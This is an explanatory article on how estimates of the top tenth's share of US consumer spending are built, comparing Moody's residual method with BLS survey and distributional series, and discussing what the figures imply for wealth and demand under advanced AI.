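# The concentration of US consumer spending among top earners, and what it implies for wealth under advanced AI

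## What a share of consumer spending measures

Consumer spending is what households pay for goods and services, from rent and groceries to air fares. Since 2025, it has been widely reported in the United States that the 10% of households with the highest incomes do nearly half of this spending. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) put the share at 49.2%, an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics. Zandi has since lowered his estimate to 45.8%. The main government survey gives 22.9%, half of Zandi's revised figure.

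The share matters because consumption is the largest part of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Briefs' *America's Top 20% Now Drive Nearly 60 Cents of Every Dollar Spent* (2026) gives the usual round figure of two-thirds; others round up to 70%. Business investment, government purchases and net exports make up the rest. So if the top tenth does 45.8% of consumer spending, its purchases are about 31% of GDP, and if it does 22.9%, about 15%. Either way, most of GDP is not consumption by the top tenth. A company's spending on a data center counts as investment, so it is not included in the consumer spending share.

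Popular accounts draw conclusions that go beyond the figure itself. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the wealth manager Peter Mallouk, who used the figure to explain why the economy can look strong while millions of people feel they are falling behind. A columnist on the investment site Advisor Perspectives (2025) asked why businesses or politicians would care about some 80 million workers if the economy can thrive without their spending.

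That is very close to a question people ask about artificial intelligence (AI). If machines do most of the work and the income goes to whoever owns them, who buys the output? Robert Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, sees no answer unless the public gets a share of the gains. On the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, replies that AI companies can buy from one another. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out how far labor's share of income would have to fall before weak demand made the economy shrink. None of them relies on the spending share. Others understandably do, since an economy that depends on a few people's demand seems less speculative if a tenth of households already accounts for half of consumption.

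CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo from a future recession, uses the same number to argue the opposite. It puts the top tenth at more than 50% of consumer spending. In its scenario, AI takes the jobs of well-paid office workers, and consumption collapses because so few people did so much of the spending. The memo treats the top tenth as employees whom AI will replace, while the opposing argument treats them as owners whom AI will enrich. A share of spending by income group cannot show which is right.

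### Income, saving, spending and wealth

Disposable income is a household's income after taxes, counting government transfers such as Social Security. The household spends some of it and saves the rest. The saving rate is the fraction it saves. Wealth is a different sort of quantity: the value of what the household owns, minus its debts, on a given day. Income, spending and saving are amounts per year. Two equations connect them:

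spending = disposable income − saving

change in wealth = saving + change in the value of what the household already owns

(Gifts and inheritances also move wealth from one household to another.)

Suppose an economy has $100 of disposable income, of which the top tenth gets $35. According to the Berkeley economist Antoine Levy, cited in an Advisor Perspectives (2026) column on the K-shaped economy, most estimates of the top tenth's share fall between 30% and 37%. Suppose also that the top tenth saves 15% of its income and everyone else saves 2%, rates chosen only for illustration.

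| | Top tenth | Other nine tenths | All households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable income | $35.00 | $65.00 | $100.00 |
| Saving | $5.25 | $1.30 | $6.55 |
| Spending | $29.75 | $63.70 | $93.45 |
| Share of income | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Share of spending | 32% | 68% | 100% |
| Share of saving | 80% | 20% | 100% |

In the example, the top tenth receives 35% of the income, does 32% of the spending and does 80% of the saving. Its spending share is slightly below its income share because it saves at a higher rate than everyone else. In general, a group's share of spending exceeds its share of income only if it saves a smaller fraction of its income than everyone else does. Even if the top tenth saved nothing, its spending share would reach only 35.5%. A spending share near one half would therefore require the top tenth either to receive much more than $35 of every $100 of income or to spend heavily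 out of wealth.

The bottom row is the one that bears on the future distribution of wealth. One household in ten accounts for four-fifths of each year's new saving, though the spending shares alone would suggest a moderately unequal economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell takes up the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. The argument depends on saving and returns, and a share of spending measures neither.

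If income in the example becomes more concentrated, with $10 moving from the other nine tenths to the top tenth and both saving rates unchanged, the top tenth's share of spending rises from 32% to about 41.5%. Total spending falls by $1.30, because the $10 now goes to people who save 15% of it instead of 2%. Much of the disagreement over AI and demand is about whether somebody borrows and invests that $1.30 or firms lose it in sales.

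Wealth also grows when asset prices rise, which in practice often matters more than saving. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the wealth of the top tenth rose by $5 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, compared with $150 billion for the bottom half. The top tenth could not have saved $5 trillion in three months, so most of the increase must have come from rising prices of shares and other assets.

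The government's national accounts leave these capital gains out of disposable income, so a household that is getting richer can appear to be overspending. Suppose a couple has $150,000 of disposable income and $2 million in shares. The shares rise by 10%, and the couple feels richer and spends $170,000. Its saving is minus $20,000 and its saving rate is minus 13%, but its wealth has gone up by $180,000. A group of such households can spend more than its income for years, as long as share prices keep rising.

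### Level, trend and recent growth

Headlines about the top tenth tend to conflate three questions: what share of spending it does now, whether that share has risen over the decades, and whose spending accounts for the growth of the past few years. The answers can differ, and some may deserve more confidence than others. Zandi told Advisor Perspectives that he would not insist on the 45% level, but would strongly defend the claim that the share has risen steadily over the past 30 to 35 years.

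A share can be high without rising. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimates that the wealthiest households account for roughly 40% of consumer spending and finds that this share has been about stable for 25 years. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) points out that this need not contradict the New York Fed's evidence that high earners have led recent spending. If the share fell for some years and then recovered, a study covering only the recovery would find spending by the rich growing faster than spending by other households, even though the share ended near where it began.

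The arithmetic is most misleading when applied to growth. A group's contribution to growth is its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. If every household spent 3% more next year, a top tenth with 45.8% of spending would account for 45.8% of the growth. The headline "the rich drive nearly half of growth" would be true, even though the distribution of spending hadn't changed.

A group can supply all the growth in consumer spending while its share of the total rises only slightly. Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reports Zandi's estimate that the top fifth's spending rose 4% after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the other 80%'s spending did not rise at all. On those numbers, the top fifth supplied all the growth in consumption, but its share of the total, which Zandi puts at 60%, rose by only about one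 percentage point, assuming prices rose equally for both groups.

The level of the share is relevant to whether a few households could sustain demand in an automated economy. The trend is relevant to whether the US economy has already moved in that direction, because a share that had always been 45.8% would not show any movement. Recent growth is better evidence of who has gained from the current boom, but it covers only a few years, so it may reflect the stock market as much as any lasting change.

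### Falling behind relatively and absolutely

A group can fall behind relatively, when its share of spending drops, or absolutely, when its spending drops after inflation. Suppose the bottom 80% spends $60 of an economy's total $100, and a generation later, at constant prices, it spends $80 of $200. Its share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but it buys a third more than it used to. If a recession instead cuts everyone's spending by a tenth, every group is worse off but no group's share changes.

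Moody's evidence for recent years mostly shows the bottom 80% falling behind the top fifth, while their own spending after inflation stayed flat or nearly flat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the claim that these households' spending had not risen after inflation since the pandemic began. Pringle cites later figures that are slightly higher, with the group's spending growing 4.5% since the pandemic, compared with inflation of 3.9% and growth of 8.3% for the top fifth. These figures make sense only as yearly rates, which would mean the bottom 80% had a small gain of about half a percent a year after inflation.

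The label "K-shaped economy" obscures the difference between a fall in spending and slower growth. Christopher Rugaber (2025), in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*, traces the phrase to the pandemic, when the economist Peter Atwater popularized it for a recovery in which some people's fortunes rose as others' fell. The lower arm of a K points down, but writers now use the phrase for any gap in growth rates, including in years when both groups spend more.

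Spending is also an imperfect guide to how well people live. In *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, a review for the Minneapolis Fed, Jeff Horwich (2026) notes that faster spending growth among poor households might only mean that food and other necessities cost more.

### What a ranking by income leaves out

Nearly all these figures sort households by income. A household needs roughly $175,000 to $200,000 a year to be in the top fifth, according to the thresholds in the Inquirer and Pringle articles. Two well-paid professionals who live together easily earn more than that, even if they rent their home and own few shares. A retired person with $5 million in shares might receive $40,000 a year in dividends, borrow another $150,000 against the shares, and spend almost all of the $190,000. Because borrowed money is not income, the retiree ranks in the lower half, and this spending counts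 as the consumption of a low-income household.

Horwich notes that people with large assets can fund very high spending by borrowing against them, so tables by income may put them in the wrong group. Surveys also probably miss many of the country's 1,100 or more billionaires. It is hard to say with confidence whether ranking by income raises or lowers the top tenth's share. It lowers the share by placing rich retirees in lower groups, but it also puts people in the top tenth who had one unusually good year and may spend accordingly.

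It takes about twice as many households to account for a similar proportion of stock ownership when they are ranked by income rather than wealth. Pringle reports that the top fifth by income holds almost 90% of corporate equities and mutual funds, while Rugaber reports that the wealthiest tenth holds roughly 87% of the stock market. Wealth is the better ranking for studying who would own the gains from AI, but spending data are rarely broken down by wealth.

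Ranking households by spending itself would give the top tenth the largest possible share, because no other tenth spends more. In a technical note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) ranks households by spending after dividing each household's total by the square root of the number of people in it. A family of four that spends $100,000 then counts as $50,000, the same as a person living alone who spends $50,000. Two shares for "the top tenth" are comparable only if the households were ranked the same way.

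### Where the numbers come from

Most of the figures in the debate go back to a handful of sources:

- The Consumer Expenditure Survey (CE), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs, asks households what they pay out of their own pockets, through about 20,000 interviews and 11,000 spending diaries.
- Personal consumption expenditures (PCE) are the national-accounts total, which adds spending on households' behalf, such as employer health insurance and Medicare, but does not split it by income.
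- The Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures is an experimental series in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the CE to spread the PCE total across households.
- The Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) is the Federal Reserve's survey of wealth and income, which it carries out every three years with a deliberately large sample of rich households.
- The Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA), which the Federal Reserve has published since 2019, combine the SCF with national totals to estimate each group's wealth every quarter, an idea that goes back to its former chair Alan Greenspan.
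- Moody's Analytics estimates each income group's saving from Federal Reserve data on assets, subtracts it from the group's disposable income, and calls the remainder spending. The remainder is personal outlays, which are PCE plus interest payments and some transfers.
- The Bank of America Institute reports credit and debit card spending by the bank's own customers, in three income groups.
- The New York Fed tracks retail purchases by a panel of 200,000 households that the market research firm Numerator surveys.

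## The estimate that the top tenth does nearly half of US spending

The estimate that the top tenth does nearly half of US consumer spending comes from a spreadsheet that Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics updates every quarter. The spreadsheet calculates each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its income, a residual method that uses no records of purchases.

It makes sense to estimate spending indirectly because the richest households, who matter most to the answer, are also the most reluctant to talk about their incomes and spending, as Advisor Perspectives points out. Data on their assets are easier to find. Financial institutions report to the Federal Reserve how much households hold and borrow, and the Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF), with its large sample of rich families, shows which groups hold what. Zandi also starts from national totals, so the spending of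 all the groups adds up to the official figure.

Zandi attributes the result to rising asset prices. When shares and houses gain value, their owners are closer to their savings goals, so they can spend more of each year's income. The well-off "save less than they would otherwise", he wrote in a February 2025 report quoted in Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending*. In *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer*, Zandi (2026) explains today's low saving rate the same way, writing that rich households "don't need to save, because their nest egg is now much larger". If he is right, the top tenth's share of spending should rise and fall with asset prices, and in the Moody's series it does.

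### How the calculation works

Scott Hoyt, an economist at Moody's Analytics, explained how the firm estimates saving in a commentary on the money that households put aside during the pandemic. Taking Hoyt (2023), in *Who Holds the Excess Savings?*, together with Horwich's account of the final steps, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Use the SCF to find what share of each type of asset and debt each income group holds.
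2. Take from the Fed's Financial Accounts, a quarterly record of what households as a whole own and owe, the amount that households added to each type or took out of it.
3. Split each amount among the groups in proportion to their holdings, and add up the results. This gives each group's share of saving.
4. Apply those shares to total personal saving in the national accounts.
5. Divide total disposable income among the groups, using income shares from the SCF.
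6. Subtract each group's saving from its income.

An example shows how the third step works. In the 1998 SCF, the top fifth of households by income held 83.1% of publicly traded shares, 51.3% of the money in checking accounts and 54.7% of mortgage debt. Suppose that in a later quarter households as a whole sell $100 billion of shares, add $200 billion to their checking accounts and take on $50 billion of new mortgages. Their total saving is $50 billion. The top fifth is assigned 83.1% of the share sales (−$83.1 billion), 51.3% of the deposits (+$102.6 billion) and 54.7% of the borrowing (−$27.4 billion), so its saving is about −$8 billion. The other four fifths are assigned the remainder, about +$58 billion.

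When households sell shares, the calculation assigns most of the sales to the rich, because they own most of the shares. If nothing offsets the sales, the rich appear to save less and therefore spend more. Changes in share prices do not directly affect the estimate, because capital gains do not count as saving.

The procedure depends on the assumption in step 3 that a group that owns 83% of the shares also does 83% of the buying and selling.

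### The 1990s study behind it

The method is a quarter of a century old. In the late 1990s share prices were soaring and the personal saving rate was falling, and economists disagreed about whether the rise in share prices had caused the fall in saving. Greenspan's idea was to find out by merging the SCF with the Fed's national balance sheets. Dean Maki, one of the two Fed economists assigned to do this, told Advisor Perspectives that Greenspan was said to have sketched the idea on a napkin during a flight.

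Maki and Palumbo (2001), in *Disentangling the Wealth Effect*, set out to separate two explanations. If gains on shares directly cause people to spend more, then the households that own shares should be the ones that cut their saving. If share prices are only a sign of good economic news, every household should save less, whatever it owns. The results favored the first explanation:

| | 1992 | 2000 |
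|---|---|---|
| Saving rate, all households | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Saving rate, top fifth | 8.5% | −2.1% |
| Top fifth's share of disposable income | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Top fifth's share of spending | 42.5% | 45.8% |

The top fifth went from saving more than anyone else to spending more than its disposable income, and this accounted for the entire fall in the national saving rate. Total saving fell by about $200 billion between 1992 and 2000, as the top fifth's saving fell by $240 billion and everyone else's rose by $40 billion. The top fifth's share of income hardly changed, so nearly all of the 3.3-point rise in its share of spending came from lower saving.

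Maki and Palumbo tested this in several ways. Because households can move between income groups from year to year, they repeated the exercise with groups defined by education, which rarely changes. The saving rate of college graduates fell from 7.2% to 0.7%, while that of people without a high school diploma rose slightly. Maki and Palumbo found much the same pattern after removing universities, churches and other nonprofits, which the Fed's accounts group with households. They also estimated that each extra dollar of wealth raised yearly spending by 3 to 5 cents, in line with earlier studies that used only national totals. Zandi's rule of thumb is two cents.

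The finding that shareowners cut their saving is partly built into the method, which assigns a drop in share purchases mainly to people who own shares. An earlier study by Karen Dynan and Maki provides independent support. It followed individual households in the Consumer Expenditure Survey and found that those with larger capital gains increased their spending more, while the spending of households without shares did not follow the market.

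Maki and Palumbo report, without much comment, that by 2000 the poorest two fifths of households had saving rates above 7%, far higher than those of the rich. This could be true, but it would be surprising, and it may be a sign that splitting flows in proportion to holdings credits poorer households with deposits that others made.

The 45.8% in this table is, by coincidence, also the share that Moody's now gives for the top *tenth*. Zandi therefore attributes the same share of spending to half as many households. Rising inequality since 2000 can explain only part of that gap. Much of it comes from a different choice of income data, which matters more than anything else in the method.

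### The published figures

A February 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima, made the estimate famous. By this estimate, the top tenth of households, then those with about $250,000 a year or more, accounted for 49.7% of all spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier. The data ran to the third quarter of 2024. The series is Zandi's own, and 1989 is the year of the first SCF that researchers can safely compare with later ones. *America's consumer economy is hostage to its top earners* (Lake, 2025), in *Fortune*, called the share a record but mistakenly said the government had tracked the data since 1989.

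| Period | Top tenth | Top fifth | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three decades before 2025 | about 36% | | To Vima |
| To third quarter of 2024 | 49.7% | | To Vima |
| First quarter of 2025 | 48.5% | | Bloomberg |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 49.2% | | Bloomberg |
| **Change of method** | | | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | over 45% | 59% | Horwich |
| All of 2025 | 45.8% | | Advisor Perspectives |
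| First quarter of 2026 | | 60% | Pringle |

In the third quarter of 2025, the bottom three fifths of households did 23% of the spending, the next fifth did about 18%, and the second-highest tenth did about 13%. The top tenth therefore spent more than three times as much as the tenth just below it.

Bloomberg called 49.2% the highest figure since 1989, seven months after Moody's had published 49.7%. Bloomberg's claim can be right only if the earlier figures had since been lowered, most likely through revision. The Fed often revises its quarterly accounts, and a small change in measured saving is enough to move the spending share by half a point. Zandi averages four quarters to reduce noise, but Advisor Perspectives warns that short-term movements may still be mostly noise. The rise from 48.5% to 49.2% in the spring of 2025, which got a headline about a growing share, is only slightly larger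 than the apparent revision.

The second drop, from 49.2% to 45.8%, came from a correction to how Zandi estimates after-tax income. He used to divide the nation's after-tax income according to each group's share of income before tax, which gives the rich too much because they pay a larger part of their income in tax. Suppose households receive $120 before tax and pay $20. If the top tenth receives half of the income, $60, and pays $14 of the tax, it has $46 of the $100 that remains. The old method would have credited it with $50. In this made-up case the correction lowers the top tenth's share of spending by about four points, and the actual revision lowered it by 3.4.

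The 36% figure for the 1990s comes from the old method, so subtracting it from 45.8% would compare a before-tax figure with an after-tax one.

### What moves the answer

Beacon Economics, a consulting firm, has objected that nobody can replicate or evaluate Zandi's series because it comes from undocumented internal work. Moody's does not publish the spreadsheet, but the general method is public, and the arithmetic is simple enough to show which inputs the estimate depends on.

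Take an economy with $100 of disposable income and $4 of saving, so that households spend $96.

| Top tenth's income | Top tenth's saving | Top tenth's spending | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $5 | $43 | 45% |
| $48 | $2 | $46 | 48% |
| $38 | $5 | $33 | 34% |
| $38 | $2 | $36 | 38% |

In the rows where the top tenth saves $5, the rest of the population spends $1 more than its income. A $3 error in the top tenth's saving changes its estimated share of spending by three points, and a $10 error in its income changes it by ten. Large errors about saving are less likely, because the whole country saves only a few dollars in every $100 of income, so most of the disagreement must be about income. Zandi's estimate can only be near 45% if the top tenth receives well over $40 of every $100, and the usual objection is that its real share after taxes is closer to a third.

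The 1990s figures confirm this. Maki and Palumbo took their income shares from the Census Bureau, which gave the top fifth 43.7% of disposable income in 1992. The SCF gives it about 54% for the 1990s as a whole. If the 54% replaces the Census figure, while the balance-sheet work and the top fifth's saving in dollars stay the same, the group's share of spending in 1992 rises from 42.5% to about 53%.

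That doesn't make the saving estimate reliable, particularly over short periods. Maki and Palumbo defended the proportional split by pointing out that each group's share of each asset was stable from one SCF to the next. They argued that these shares would have moved if the rich had bought much more or much less than their proportional share. This is reasonable, but it is a weak test because a few years of purchases are small compared with what people already own. Suppose households hold $10 trillion of stock, 81% of it owned by the top fifth, and buy another $300 billion over three years. Even if the top fifth made every purchase, its ownership share would rise only to 81.6%. The SCF figures regularly move by more than that. The top fifth's share of mutual funds, for example, went from 82% in 1989 to 74% in 1992 and 72% in 1995.

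Moody's ran into this problem after the pandemic. Households had built up about $2.5 trillion of extra savings by late summer 2021 and were spending them down. Hoyt calculated that most of the money had come from the savings of the rich, and called the result puzzling. Poorer families might have been expected to run out first, since prices were rising fast. The calculation still used ownership shares from 2019. If poorer families withdrew $100 billion from their checking accounts, a fixed split like the one in the 1998 survey would wrongly count $51 billion of it as spending by the top fifth.

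Hoyt also wrote that the finding might be correct, because pay was rising unusually fast for low-wage workers and many households had reduced their debts. The commentary concluded that the data to settle the question did not exist. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima reported the opposite, that most Americans had used up their extra savings while the top tenth had kept most of theirs. The difference matters because a residual method attributes more spending to whichever group draws down its savings.

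### The Dallas Fed's version

The closest thing to an outside check is *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, by Hoham and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The two economists wanted a measure of concentration for a simulation of recessions. They followed Moody's method but deducted each household's taxes before calculating income shares, a change Zandi later adopted. They took changes in wealth from the Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts.

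Their results are for the top fifth:

| Top fifth's share of | 1990–99 | 2020 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 60% |
| Wealth | 61% | 71% |
| Spending | 53% | 57% |

For the 2020s, Advisor Perspectives puts their average at 56.5% and Zandi's at 57.2%. This close agreement answers the complaint that nobody could reproduce the estimate, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because both calculations use income shares from the SCF and saving from the Fed's accounts. An error in either source would appear in both. Maki told Advisor Perspectives that he still thought wealth effects were important, but did not know enough about Zandi's changes to the method to comment on them.

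Other economists have been more receptive to the estimate. Ferguson and Storm, in *Trump and Wealth-Price Inflation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, had already argued that rich households' gains on shares and houses were driving consumption. They had minor reservations about Moody's figures in February 2025 but thought none of them material. Zandi changed the method within about a year, and the top tenth's share of spending fell by more than three percentage points.

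Zandi defends the estimate by arguing that its trend is more reliable than its level, which is sound if the error stays constant. If the SCF gives the top tenth $10 too much of every $100 of income every year, the group's estimated spending share will always be about ten points too high, but the change in that share will be about right. If the error grows, the estimated change will be wrong too. The old treatment of taxes probably made the error grow, because the method overstated the top tenth's after-tax income by more as its share of pre-tax income rose.

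The Dallas figures are a problem for this defense, because they support Zandi's current level better than the trend. Pringle reports Zandi's estimate that the top fifth did 50% of spending in the run-up to the internet bubble and does 60% now, a rise of ten points. Hoham and Yang find a rise of four points. The two are not fully comparable, because Zandi's 60% is the latest reading, while the Dallas figures are averages over several years, which flatten peaks. Zandi's average for the 2020s gives a rise of about seven points, still nearly twice the Dallas figure.

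On the Dallas figures, the top fifth's share of spending has risen over thirty years mainly because its share of income has risen. In the 1990s its share of spending was one point below its share of income. In the 2020s it was three points below, so the top fifth now saves more relative to everyone else. If rising wealth had steadily led the rich to save less, the gap should have narrowed. The wealth effect may well explain swings within a boom, as it seems to have done between 1992 and 2000. The top fifth was already doing over half of all consumer spending before the internet boom ended, decades before investors made money from AI shares.

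## The survey estimates of a stable share near a quarter

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households every year what they spend in the Consumer Expenditure Survey (CE), the source of the 22.9% figure for the top tenth in 2024. The top tenth's share of spending was 23.5% in 2014, the first year for which BLS gives a figure for the group, according to Advisor Perspectives. That share did not rise over the decade, even though stock prices rose a great deal.

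### How the survey works

Census Bureau staff collect the data for BLS in two ways. They interview one sample of households every three months, up to four times, about large or regular payments such as rent, cars and utility bills. A separate sample records its purchases for two consecutive weeks, because few people can remember small purchases for three months. The interviews alone cover about 95% of the spending.

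The survey counts what households pay out of their own pockets. It includes rent but not repayments of mortgage principal, which BLS regards as turning one kind of saving into another. It also excludes insurance premiums paid by employers and medical bills paid by Medicare. Its total does include personal insurance and pension contributions, which average $10,175 a household and which the national accounts mostly treat as taxes or saving. Even so, Horwich puts the CE total at less than 60% of PCE, the national-accounts total.

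The top tenth's share of spending is its average spending divided by ten times the overall average, since each tenth contains the same number of households. FRED's *Expenditures*, a table from the St. Louis Fed's data service, gives 2024 averages of $179,513 for the top tenth and $78,527 for all households, which makes the share 22.9%. From 2014 to 2024, the top tenth's average rose 43%, while the average for all households rose between 46% and 47%.

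The newest results are in BLS's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), released at the end of October. The average household spent $81,905 in 2025, while the average household in the top fifth, which starts at an income of $160,635, spent $159,512. That gives the top fifth 39% of all spending. BLS reports tenths in separate tables, but the top fifth's share is close to its average of 38.3% so far this decade and about 20 points below Zandi's figure for the same group. The federal government shutdown stopped the survey in October and November 2025, and BLS reweighted the remaining responses to compensate, so small changes from 2024 mean little.

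The survey's figures for the top fifth go back much further than those for the top tenth, and they show no rise either. Beacon Economics, the consulting firm that criticized Zandi's series, notes that the top fifth's share peaked around 1999 and has drifted down since.

### Spreading the national total across households

A survey that misses two fifths of consumption could easily get the shares wrong if the rich do most of the missing spending. BLS's experimental series therefore adjusts each household's interview record until all the records add up to PCE. BLS's *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* describes the steps, which are easiest to follow for a single household, such as an invented family of three that owns its house and has health insurance through an employer.

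1. The family reports $12,000 of mortgage interest, property tax and upkeep. BLS replaces this with the rent the family thinks its house would fetch, say $36,000, because PCE treats homeowners as tenants who pay rent to themselves.
2. BLS adds the average amount that employers in the family's state pay toward a family insurance policy. For people on Medicare or Medicaid, it adds the average cost per enrollee.
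3. For small items that the interviews miss, BLS copies the purchases in the diaries of similar households in the same income fifth.
4. If the family is among the 5% that spend the most, BLS replaces its total with one from a statistical formula, to allow for rich households that underreport their spending or do not take part.
5. BLS multiplies the family's spending in each of 150 categories by whatever factor makes all households add up to the national total. In 2022 households reported only 48% of the spending on furniture and household equipment in the national accounts, so $2,000 of furniture becomes about $4,200. They overstated housing by 24%, so the $36,000 of rent comes down to about $29,000.
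6. BLS divides the family's new total by the square root of three, its number of members, and ranks it against other households.

The results are close to those of the raw survey. Horwich reports that the top tenth accounted for 26.3% of spending in 2000, 25.0% in 2020 and 25.7% in 2023, the latest year in the series, which BLS last updated in March 2025. *A Distributional Approach to U.S. Personal Consumption Expenditures* (Garner, Martin and colleagues, 2024) found that the top fifth accounted for between 39.4% and 41.6% of spending from 2017 to 2021. That share was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic kept people from traveling and eating out, and the government sent money to poorer households.

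Changes in method matter about as much as changes in behavior at this scale. *Summary of Methodology Changes*, by Garner, Martin and colleagues, reports that the top tenth's share for 2022 fell from 27.3% to 26.5% when the same BLS economists moved to 150 categories and revised several other steps. That revision is slightly larger than the share's rise between 2020 and 2023.

Adding the missing spending barely changes the shares because much of it is health care, which employers and the government pay for across the whole population. In 2021 health care services were 21.9% of the bottom fifth's consumption and 11.7% of the top fifth's. Beacon Economics uses this point against Zandi, and a simple calculation strengthens it. If the survey captures 60% of consumption and the top fifth accounts for 39% of that, the top fifth would have to account for more than 90% of the rest to reach 60% of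 the total. The rest includes Medicare, Medicaid and most employers' insurance premiums, so a 60% share is impossible unless the survey is also badly wrong about the spending it captures.

### Two different top tenths

Horwich describes the hybrid series as showing shares by income, but BLS ranks households by size-adjusted spending. This supports the case against Moody's, because ranking by spending gives the top tenth the largest possible share. On the same data, the top tenth by income must account for less than 26% of spending.

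BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, have matched the series with income data. Using the matched data, Hoham and Yang estimate that the top tenth of households by income accounts for roughly 20% of consumption. According to BEA's *readme for summary file* (2026), only 4.3% of all households were in the top tenth for both income and consumption in 2023, so more than half of the top tenth by income was outside the top tenth by consumption.

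| Source | Ranking | Top tenth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | Income before tax | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) |
| Distribution of PCE | Size-adjusted spending | 25.7% (2023) | 39.4–41.6% (2017–2021) |
| Joint BEA and BLS data | Size-adjusted disposable income | roughly 20% (since 2004) | 35% (since 2004) |
| Moody's Analytics | Income | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (early 2026) |

The first three rows all use the CE's record of who buys what, so they are not independent. If rich households underreport their spending to interviewers, all three shares are too low.

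### The formula for the top 5%

BLS knows that this is a danger, and the fourth step above is its remedy. It assumes that spending among the top 5% follows a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail in which a few households spend many times as much as the rest. The curve has a "shape" that sets how long the tail is, and BLS uses a shape of 2. This means that a quarter of the households in the top 5% spend more than twice the cutoff for the group, and a ninth spend more than three times the cutoff. The average follows from the shape:

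average spending in the tail = cutoff × shape ÷ (shape − 1)

A Pareto shape parameter of 2 sets average spending in the top 5% of households at exactly twice the cutoff for that group, regardless of what those households reported.

The same formula implies that the top 1% does about 45% of the spending of the top 5%. In the technical note on its method, BLS publishes shares of 8.7% for the top 1% and 19.1% for the top 5%, a ratio of 46%. So the published figure for the top 1% mostly reflects the formula's assumption, with a little added by the later steps.

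The assumption also affects the top tenth's share. BLS says the adjustment accounts for about 17% of the top tenth's consumption, so without it a share of 27% would be between 23% and 24%. With a shape of 1.5 instead of 2, average spending in the tail would be three times the cutoff instead of twice, and the top tenth's share would rise to roughly a third. Garner, Martin and colleagues chose 2 based on research on incomes and their own judgment, since there are no tax records of spending from which to estimate it. They call the adjustment preliminary.

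The formula also affects the trend, the part of the survey evidence that Zandi's critics rely on most. BLS uses the same shape every year. If the richest 1% had pulled far ahead of households near the cutoff since 2000, the formula would have reset their spending to the same multiple of the cutoff each time, and only the category totals in the fifth step could have shown some of the change. The hybrid series is therefore good evidence that spending did not become more concentrated among the lower 95% of households, but weak evidence about the very top, where a boom in share prices would have most of its effect.

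### Whether the categories the rich buy grow faster

The steady 40% share mentioned earlier, estimated by Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), is that of the top fifth over 25 years. Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026) reports that Pantheon's economist Samuel Tombs puts the bottom fifth's share at roughly 9%. Both figures match the BLS hybrid so closely that they probably come from it, in which case Pantheon's estimate is not independent evidence of a stable share.

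Its test of growth is new, however. Tombs reasoned that if rich households were driving the expansion, the categories they dominate should have grown fastest in 2025, but they did not. The top fifth accounts for two thirds of spending on cars and buys about a third of all clothing, yet car sales rose 2% while spending on clothing rose 6%. Across all categories, Tombs found the top fifth's share was "a remarkably poor predictor" of growth.

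This is weaker evidence against Zandi than it seems. Suppose he is right that the top fifth's spending rose 4% after inflation in a year when nobody else's rose. If each group spread its growth evenly over everything it buys, a category in which the top fifth does two thirds of the spending would grow by 2.7%, and one in which it does a third would grow by 1.3%. That difference is small next to the four-point gap between clothing and cars, which could come from prices, fashion or the timing of a new model, so a test like this could easily miss a real difference in spending growth between the top fifth and everyone else.

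The car figure also has a problem if it comes from a ranking by spending, because buying a $50,000 car may itself put a family in the top fifth that year. Car buyers would then look rich even when many have ordinary incomes.

Pantheon also reports that high-income households built up liquid assets faster in 2025 than in 2024, and interprets this as growing caution. This fits poorly with Zandi's view that the rich now feel little need to save, but it doesn't refute it, because a household that sells shares and puts the money in the bank has more liquid assets without having saved anything.

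### The argument from income

The best argument against Zandi's figure relies on income and saving rates, not a survey of spending. Antoine Levy made it in a thread on X that critics of the estimate often cite. The top tenth probably receives about half of all income before tax, but most estimates put its share after taxes and transfers at 30% to 37%. Since people with high incomes also tend to save a larger share of their income, the group's share of spending must be lower still.

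Newer data put the income share near the top of Levy's range. The group received 36% of disposable income in 2024, the highest share since the series began, according to *U.S. income data for 2024...* (2026) from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that tracks the BEA figures.

If that is right, Zandi's figure would require a pattern of saving that few people would recognize in American households. In an economy with $100 of disposable income and $4 of saving, households spend $96, and 45.8% of that is $44. A top tenth with $36 of income would have to spend 22% more than it received. The other nine tenths would spend $52 of their $64, saving 19% of their income.

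Beacon Economics makes the same argument about the top fifth, using Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures that draw on tax records. In those figures, the top fifth receives roughly half of income after taxes and transfers. To do 60% of the spending, that group would have to spend about 15% more than its income. BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income* is in line with the CBO figures, showing the top fifth with 52.8% of income before tax in 2024.

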